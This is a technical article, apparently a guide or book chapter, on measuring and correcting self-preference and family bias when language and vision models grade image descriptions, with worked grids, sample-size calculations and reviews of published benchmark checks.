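Many statements in an image description are either right or wrong, even though the description as a whole rarely is. People can check whether a cake has five candles or whether the cup is to the left of the plate. An evaluator can then select pairs of descriptions that disagree on a checked fact and see which description the grader scores higher. This test measures the grader's errors only on checked facts, and it reveals little about completeness.

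### A control for uncertainty

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer isn't necessarily biased. If it couldn't solve the problem, it may not recognize the correct solution either, and it might have chosen any model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens.

They start with a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. They then find another model whose answer was also worse than the reference. The judge compares each of the two inferior answers with the reference, and the measure of bias is

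Δ = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses the other model's inferior answer)

If several other models also gave inferior answers, the second term is their average. The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, including both of those by Chen and colleagues described above, with a total of 37,448 comparisons. It removed 89.6% of the self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The effect varied greatly between judges:

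| Judge | Task | Chose own inferior answer | Left after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

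Qwen2.5-0.5B chose inferior answers about half the time no matter who wrote them, which supports the suspicion that its high DBG score came from guessing. The two large models kept about a third of their self-preference. Evaluators usually choose strong models as graders, so the average of 89.6% is too optimistic for the graders they use. However, the mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 questions.

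Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the test with written reasoning. Reasoning reduced self-preference for some judges but seemed to increase it for Qwen models, so reasoning isn't a dependable remedy.

The method's matching is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. If the other model's mistake is obvious and the judge's own is subtle, a fair judge will choose its own answer more often. The researchers tried using only answers with the same mistake, and then only models of similar ability. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise.

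For a cycle-consistency score, the control can also remove too much. Suppose a subject model and a related grader both mistake goats for antelopes. The grader accepts "antelope" from any model, so the control shows no self-preference. But the subject model writes "antelope" more often than unrelated models do, so the grader's mistake still raises its score more than theirs. The control therefore helps separate favoritism from shared errors, but a result of zero doesn't mean the grader is safe to use.

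### A test for image descriptions

An evaluator can combine these methods to test a grader before relying on it. The test starts with a random sample of images and two descriptions of each, one from the grader's own family and one from an unrelated model. People who don't know which model wrote which description rate both against the image, or count how many of their statements are correct. The grader's error on a description is its score minus the human rating, and the family gap is

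gap = average error on its own family − average error on the others

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Descriptions | Human rating | Grader's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own family | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Unrelated models | 74 | 76 | +2 |

The gap is 6 points, enough to rank the grader's own family first even though people rated it second. The 2-point error on the unrelated models is mostly harmless leniency.

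Cycle scores such as a cosine or an intersection over union are on a different scale from human ratings, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The evaluator can fit a line that predicts the cycle score from the human rating, using only the unrelated models' descriptions. The error is the actual cycle score minus the predicted one.

Something other than family could also cause the gap. If the family writes long descriptions and the grader overrates length, the gap will be positive even though the grader would treat any long description the same way. Scoring the same descriptions with an unrelated grader helps detect this. If that grader's gap is 5 points, only 1 of the 6 points is specific to the family.

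The gap needs an interval, because a different sample of images would give a different result. For each image, the evaluator subtracts the error on the unrelated description from the error on the family's description. If these differences have a standard deviation s over n images, the 95% interval is

gap ± 1.96 · s/√n

With s = 20 and 100 images, a gap of 3 points has an interval from about −1 to 7. This doesn't show that the grader is unbiased, since a bias of 6 points would also fit the data. With several descriptions per image, the evaluator should first average their scores for each image, because errors on the same image tend to be correlated.

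### How many images the test needs

The required sample depends on the smallest gap that matters. For a 90% chance of detecting a gap of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of images is about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² · (s/Δ)² ≈ 10.5 · (s/Δ)²

Ansari and colleagues used the same standards and calculated that they needed about 119 paired observations to detect a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The formula gives 117, because it leaves out a small correction. With an assumed standard deviation of 20 points, the numbers are as follows:

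| Gap to detect | Images needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 168 | ± 3.0 |
| 3 points | 467 | ± 1.8 |
| 2 points | 1,050 | ± 1.2 |
| 1 point | 4,200 | ± 0.6 |

Detecting a 3-point gap with two descriptions per image and three raters per description would take about 2,800 ratings. This assumes a standard deviation of 20, but the real value could be quite different, so a pilot with about 50 images is worthwhile. If the standard deviation is 10, a quarter as many images will be enough.

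Measuring how often graders accept wrong descriptions takes more work, because a good subject model gets most descriptions right. In the earlier example, an unrelated grader accepts 10% of the wrong descriptions and a related grader accepts 22%. If the two graders' mistakes are independent, detecting this difference requires about 190 wrong descriptions. If 20% of all descriptions are wrong, people have to check about 950 descriptions to find that many wrong ones.

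If the related grader accepts 13% instead of 22%, the test needs about 2,370 wrong descriptions, or nearly 12,000 in total. Few evaluators would need that much precision, since the difference would raise the subject model's average score by only 0.6 points out of 100.

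## How to set up an evaluation in which no model grades itself

Human ratings can show how much a grader favors models from its own family, but few evaluators can collect thousands of ratings for every comparison. A cross-evaluation grid, in which graders from several families score every tested model, needs fewer human ratings. The ranking uses only the scores each model receives from graders outside its family.

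### Choosing the graders

For every model involved, the evaluator first records its developer, its backbone, its vision encoder and any other model that wrote or corrected its training captions. The record should also cover models in minor roles, such as the one that wrote the questions or the encoder that compares two pictures.

If sharing any part counts two models as related, too few graders may remain, since many open models use CLIP or a Qwen backbone. In that case, a shared vision encoder is the easiest overlap to accept, because the evidence that it causes bias by itself is weaker than that for backbones and reused captions.

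If a company hasn't published a model's lineage, the evaluator can give all candidates the same few hundred multiple-choice questions about images and count how often each pair chooses the same wrong answer. If one pair shares wrong answers much more often than the others, it is safer to treat those two models as one family.

The next step is to pick at least three graders of different lineage, if possible including one that isn't a subject. If there are only two and they disagree about a subject, the disagreement doesn't show which grader is wrong. A third grader also ensures that every subject still has two outside graders after the evaluator removes the one related to it. In a redraw loop, a grader consists of an image generator and a comparator, so three generators that share a comparator aren't fully independent.

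### Testing the graders on known answers

The next step is to test each grader on descriptions already known to be correct or wrong. People write or verify a set of correct descriptions, then copy each one and change a single fact that should mislead the grader, such as calling the goat a deer when both animals are in the picture. The grader's success rates on the two sets estimate h and c from the earlier inflation formula. With 200 descriptions in each set, rates of 0.90 and 0.10 have standard errors of about 0.02. A grader with similar rates on both sets is not useful, whatever model family it belongs to.

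Some of the wrong copies should repeat mistakes that the subject models made in a pilot, because invented errors may be easier to notice. A model related to a subject model shouldn't write the copies.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on text in *CSWBench*, a benchmark that scores stories that switch between Chinese and English. In 36 stories, they swapped pairs of English passages so that the right words appeared in the wrong places. After eight swaps, the average score for the whole text had fallen from 3.70 to 2.90 out of 5. Swapping Chinese passages, as a control, lowered it to 3.14. About 70% of the drop therefore also appeared in the control, so most of it was probably a response to disorder in general. A test with wrong copies needs a control of this kind, such as a harmless rewording of the same sentence.

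### Running the grid

Every grader now scores every description, including those from its own family. All graders should get the same inputs, questions and number of attempts. Otherwise two graders' scores may differ because of what the graders were shown, as could have happened on DLC-Bench, where one grader was given the image and the other wasn't. The evaluator should fix these conditions before seeing any descriptions.

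The number of gradings is the number of subjects times graders times images times attempts. Five subjects, four graders and 500 images with one attempt each make 10,000 gradings. Text-only readers need little compute for this. With an image generator that takes 28 seconds per picture, like Z-Image in the satellite study, generating 10,000 pictures would take about 78 hours.

The evaluator then sets aside the cells in which subject and grader belong to the same family. These cells don't count toward the ranking, but the evaluator keeps them to measure how large the bias was.

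### A worked grid

Suppose three unrelated models, A, B and C, describe the same images and grade one another. The true quality of their descriptions is 70 for A, 72 for B and 68 for C. As graders, A adds 3 points to everything, B subtracts 3, and C is neutral. Each also adds 5 points to its own descriptions. The evaluator sees only these scores:

| Subject model | Graded by A | Graded by B | Graded by C |
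|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 67 | 70 |
| B | 75 | 74 | 72 |
| C | 71 | 65 | 73 |

If each model grades itself, A, B and C score 78, 74 and 73, so A wins although B is better. Averaging only the outside graders gives A 68.5, B 73.5 and C 68. The order is now right, but B leads A by 5 points instead of the true 2, and A leads C by 0.5 instead of 2. The gaps are wrong because each model's average leaves out a different grader. B's average leaves out the strictest grader, which is B itself, and A's leaves out the most lenient, which is A.

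Subtracting each grader's average before combining the scores doesn't quite work either, because each average leaves out a different subject. Grader A's average over B and C is 73, grader B's over A and C is 66, and grader C's over A and B is 71. After the subtraction, both gaps are 1.5 instead of 2.

The better method is to estimate quality and leniency together, using only the six outside cells:

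score = qᵢ + lⱼ + error

Here qᵢ is the quality of subject i and lⱼ is the leniency of grader j. Least squares, the usual way of fitting such a model, chooses the values that make the squared errors as small as possible. In this example the answer is also visible by eye, because any two subjects share one outside grader, whose leniency cancels:

| Comparison | Shared outside grader | Difference |
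|---|---|---|
| B and A | C | 72 − 70 = 2 |
| A and C | B | 67 − 65 = 2 |
| B and C | A | 75 − 71 = 4 |

The fit recovers gaps of exactly 2 but not the absolute level, since raising every quality by a point and lowering every leniency by a point would give the same scores. If the evaluator assumes that the leniencies average zero, the quality estimates are 70, 72 and 68.

The cells set aside earlier can now be used to measure how much each model favors its own descriptions. From the estimates, A's score for its own descriptions should have been 70 + 3 = 73, but it was 78, so A's self-bonus is 5. The same subtraction gives 5 for B and C. Bias can't be separated from quality with only two models, as in the earlier example, but adding a third makes this possible as long as it is neutral between the other two.

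The grid also provides a partial check on that assumption. In the table above, B's lead over A plus A's lead over C equals B's lead over C, as it should. Suppose grader C has a bias toward A that adds 3 points, raising A's score to 73. B's lead over A then becomes −1, and the sum is 1 instead of 4. The mismatch shows that there is a problem, but six cells are too few to locate it, and the fit would put A level with B. Adding a fourth grader that isn't a subject provides three more cells and makes the inconsistent score easier to find.

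Averaging all nine cells, including the self-graded ones, would also have given gaps of exactly 2, but only because every model has the same self-bonus. If only A had the bonus, B's lead would be 0.33 points.

### Intervals and human checks

Real scores also contain noise, so each gap needs a confidence interval. The evaluator draws a new sample of images with replacement, keeps all the scores for each drawn image together, and refits the model. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimated gaps form the interval. Resampling individual scores instead would make the intervals too narrow, because a difficult image tends to lower the scores of every subject.

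Jiang and colleagues did this with 546 story outlines, keeping all the stories from each outline together. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about three pairs could look different by chance. They therefore corrected for multiple comparisons, which reduced the number of clearly different pairs in their short stories from 65 to 63.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of images. If all the graders share a preference, resampling images will reproduce it every time. The evaluator should also remove one grader at a time and refit the model. If B loses its lead when one particular grader is removed, the evaluator should report that the result depends on that grader.

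People then look at the images on which graders still disagree after the correction for leniency. The most informative cases are those where a related grader recovers the original and the outside graders fail. They can tell from the picture whether the related grader accepted a mistake or interpreted the description better. If most of these descriptions are correct, the outside graders are too weak for the task, and dropping the related grader has made the evaluation worse.

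Finally, the evaluator publishes every cell, including the same-family ones, along with the exact version of each grader. Readers who know of a relationship that the evaluator missed can then remove the affected cell and refit the model. The earlier calculation for ACON was possible only because Chung and colleagues published the scores of all 36 pairs.

### Cheaper designs

Not every comparison justifies a full grid. The main alternatives differ in cost and in how they fail:

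| Design | Gradings per description | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One outside grader | 1 | Its own preferences stay hidden |
| All graders outside the subject's family | 2 or more | Gaps are distorted unless leniency is fitted |
| A panel that keeps every grader | 1 per member | Self-preference is diluted, not removed |
| A correction learned from many judges | 1, after training on a full grid | It can spread the majority's mistakes |

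One outside grader is often enough for comparing two versions of the same model, since any bias it has probably affects both about equally. It is riskier for ranking different developers' models. In the worked example, a neutral fourth grader used alone would find gaps of exactly 2 points. If it favored A by 3 points, A would beat B 73 to 72, and the bias would not be visible from that grader's scores alone.

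Pomms, the ensemble that Koyama and colleagues built from the graders in their captioning study, is an example of a panel. They added models one at a time and fitted the weights to human ratings from Nebula, a captioning dataset with 26,382 training examples. The table shows the ensemble's self-score and its rank correlation with people, multiplied by 100, on Nebula's test set and on Flickr8k-Expert:

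| Ensemble | Self-score | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| + InternVL2.5-8B | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| + Eagle2-9B | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| + LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| + Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.52 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

Koyama and colleagues chose the five-model version because its self-score of 0.15 was the closest to zero. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on Nebula, the dataset its weights came from, but scored 2.5 points lower than GPT-4o on Flickr8k-Expert. The three-model version may be the better choice, because it agreed better with people on both datasets and its self-score was less than half of GPT-4o's.

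The values also vary between models, despite the low overall figure. The ensemble's value for LLaVA-OneVision, one of its own members, was −0.90, while its value for DeepSeek-VL2 was 0.67. Qwen2.5-VL, which is not a member, also got 0.67. Two of the five members have a Qwen backbone, which might explain Qwen2.5-VL's value, but Molmo has one too and got −0.26.

Every member of Pomms still grades its own captions. In a panel of five with equal weights, a model that gives itself 5 extra points raises its combined score by 1 point, or by 2 if a related member gives it the same bonus. Dropping the tested model and its relatives from the panel would avoid this at no extra cost, but the remaining weights would have to be refitted for each model family.

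*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than CycleGRPO, takes the last approach and corrects the judges afterward. Ten language models answered 500 text prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. The usual way to turn such results into a ranking is the Elo system from chess, which updates a model's rating R after each comparison:

R ← R + K · (result − expected result)

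The constant K determines how much one comparison counts. UDA replaces it with a value from a small neural network, which also turns the plain win or loss into a score in between. The network compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If one answer closely resembles the judge's, the network can give the verdict less weight. It trains without human ratings, by bringing each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges.

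On 100 new prompts, the correction reduced the average spread between judges by 63.4%, from 194 to 71 rating points. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. However, the plain average of the ten judges reached 0.89 without any correction. An evaluator who already has a full grid would do better to combine the judges, and UDA makes more sense for someone who can run only one judge from then on. These correlations are imprecise because they are across just ten models.

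The same experiment also showed that closer agreement among judges does not guarantee closer agreement with people. When the UDA team hid the judge's own answer from the network, the spread among judges narrowed further, to 66 points, but their correlation with people fell to 0.510, lower than with no correction.

### What published checks have found

The three recent benchmarks below include checks for whether family bias changes their results. All three concern text, so they show how to check for this bias but aren't evidence about image descriptions.

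In *CSWBench*, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded stories from twelve models, including themselves. Jiang and colleagues compared the grades with ratings from three people on 180 short stories. Relative to those ratings, GPT-5.6-Sol scored stories by other GPT models 0.52 points higher, out of 20, than stories from other families. It favored its own stories by about the same amount, 0.45 points, so preventing it from grading only its own stories would have left most of the bias in place. On 144 longer stories, they found no clear preference for the grader's own work, but the intervals for GPT-5.6-Sol extended more than a point in each direction.

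The final score is the average of two graders, which halves the bonus to about 0.26. That is still more than the 0.11-point gap between third-place GPT-5.6-Terra and fourth-place DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The bias could therefore have changed the ranking of the short stories, but the order of the twelve stayed the same when Jiang and colleagues removed GPT-5.6-Sol's scores for all GPT models.

This check is stronger for the short stories than for the long ones. It removed GPT-5.6-Sol's scores for the GPT models, so only DeepSeek graded them, while both graders still scored the other models. DeepSeek was the stricter grader on short stories, so the GPT models kept their lead there despite a disadvantage. On long stories DeepSeek was more lenient by about 2.4 points, so the change helped the GPT models and was unlikely to remove their lead. Estimating each grader's leniency and adjusting for it would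 have avoided this difference. The check also kept DeepSeek's scores for DeepSeek models.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to requests that could put children at risk, with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. The researchers saw no strong pattern of judges failing models from their own family less often. Failure rates are a weak test of this bias, though. GPT-5.4 had by far the most failures, at 58%, so a judge could be lenient toward it and still fail it more often than any other model.

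A second analysis estimated each judge's strictness and each model's quality together, much as in the worked grid. It did find a family effect, with the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict about 30% lower when judge and model came from the same family. That would turn a failure rate of 30% into about 23%. The ranking of the models broadly held because most of the differences between them were larger than this effect.

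The 7,489 verdicts in that analysis are consistent with five models rather than seven, and the published estimates cover only five. They leave out Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest failure rate at 2.3%, although its relative Opus 4.6 carries 70% of the weight in the combined score. An effect of the same size would raise Fable 5's rate only to about 3.2%, far below the 21.7% of GPT-5.5, the best model from another company. An evaluator should look beyond the raw rates, as Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did, before concluding that a panel is unbiased.

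Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *MisconceptDialogue* that the scoring rule can matter much more than the choice of grader. Five models tutored a simulated student in mathematics and were scored on how often the student then solved a new problem. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave average success rates of 81.3%, 75.4% and 78.2% for the same 2,250 conversations. A program that accepted only an exact match with the expected answer gave 42.1%. Qwen2.5-7B ranked first among the tutors with exact matching but third with each of the three judges.

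The OpenAI judge, GPT-5-mini, also played the student, so it was grading its own writing, and it gave the highest scores. A human check on two sets of 100 conversations didn't show that it was lenient. People counted 88% and 75% as successes, and GPT-5-mini counted 89% and 73%. Lee and colleagues could tell leniency from accuracy only because they had human ratings. For a cycle-consistency score, their main result suggests varying the comparator and the questions as well as the grader, because a grid can show perfect agreement between model families on a measure that misses most of what matters.

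### An audit of DOVE

DOVE, the video benchmark in *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding*, shows how to judge a result when no grid is available. DOVE's only grader is the text-only Qwen2.5-72B. The main subject is Qwen3-VL-4B before and after training, so subject and grader come from the same developer's line. These are the scores for three of the models:

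| Subject model | DOVE score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after CycleGRPO | 33.3% |

Several features of the design limit the risk. The grader reads only text, so it can't misread the video, and it doesn't rate style. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the first labels, and people checked the questions and answers before anyone looked at the models' descriptions. The remaining risk is that the two Qwen models may use words in the same way.

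The gain over the untrained model is the safer of the two main results. If the grader adds b points to any description from a Qwen model, those points cancel when the score before training is subtracted from the score after. The gain is 18.5 points (95% interval 15.8 to 21.3). To calculate the interval, the team correctly resampled whole groups of events from the same video.

In the comparison with GPT-5.6-sol, the bonus b would not cancel. If b were 4, the real lead would be 12 points instead of 16. A bonus would have to reach 16 points to account for the whole lead, which seems unlikely, and the results contain no evidence of any bonus. The untrained Qwen model even scored below GPT-5.6-sol with this grader. But without an outside grader, no measurement rules out a bonus.

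The gain could also be inflated. A grader can give undeserved credit only where a description seems to address the question, and the trained model's descriptions addressed 49% of the questions, up from 25% before training. If the grader wrongly credited a tenth of these, it would add 4.9 points after training and 2.5 before, so about 2.4 points of the gain would be spurious. Training could also have made the descriptions easier to read especially for Qwen models, because a Qwen model had to find the events from them.

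Testing whether the 16-point lead holds would take little compute. Two graders from unrelated model families would be enough, and each would do 3,669 text-only gradings, covering 1,223 questions for each of the three sets of descriptions. People could then check the answers on which the graders disagree.

### Models trained on their own loop

A model trained on a cycle-consistency score needs a grader that was not used in its training, preferably one from another model family. This applies to every part of the loop. If DreamSim provided the reward, for example, a different comparator should score the test.

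The case is clearest when one model learned both roles, as in CycleGRPO. The evaluator can then combine the old and new versions of each role and add an outside grader. With invented scores for a region loop, the result might look like this:

| Descriptions from | Old version finds the region | New version finds the region | Outside model finds the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 | 56 | 52 |
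| New version | 55 | 64 | 57 |

The model's own score has risen by 14 points, from 50 to 64, but only part of that gain comes from better descriptions. With the old version as the grader, the new descriptions score 5 points higher than the old ones. The new version is also 6 points better at finding regions from the old descriptions. The remaining 3 points suggest that the two roles have adapted to each other. The new descriptions also gain 5 points with the outside model as the grader, and this is the figure to report for the descriptions. If they had gained nothing with the outside model, they might be useful only to the model that wrote them.

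The images should also be new to the model. Otherwise, it may have learned which phrases score well for particular pictures, and even an outside grader could reward some of them.

### Errors common to all families

A grid detects bias through disagreement between graders, so it can't detect a mistake that every grader accepts. Suppose B regularly calls goats antelopes, and graders A, B and C all accept the word. B's true quality might be 67 instead of 72, which would put it last. The nine scores in the worked grid would stay the same, the fit would still put B first, and all the consistency checks would pass.

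Adding more graders helps only if one of them recognizes the goat. Otherwise it makes the wrong result look more certain. The corrections have the same limit. The UDA team acknowledges that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, pulling every judge toward the average may reinforce it. Lee and colleagues say that their human ratings only partly protect against biases that all language-model judges share.

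For this reason, people should check a fairly large random sample of the descriptions that all the graders accepted, as well as the disputed ones. If they find no mistakes in a sample of 100, the share of wrong descriptions among all accepted ones could still be about 3%. With a sample of 300, it could still be about 1%.
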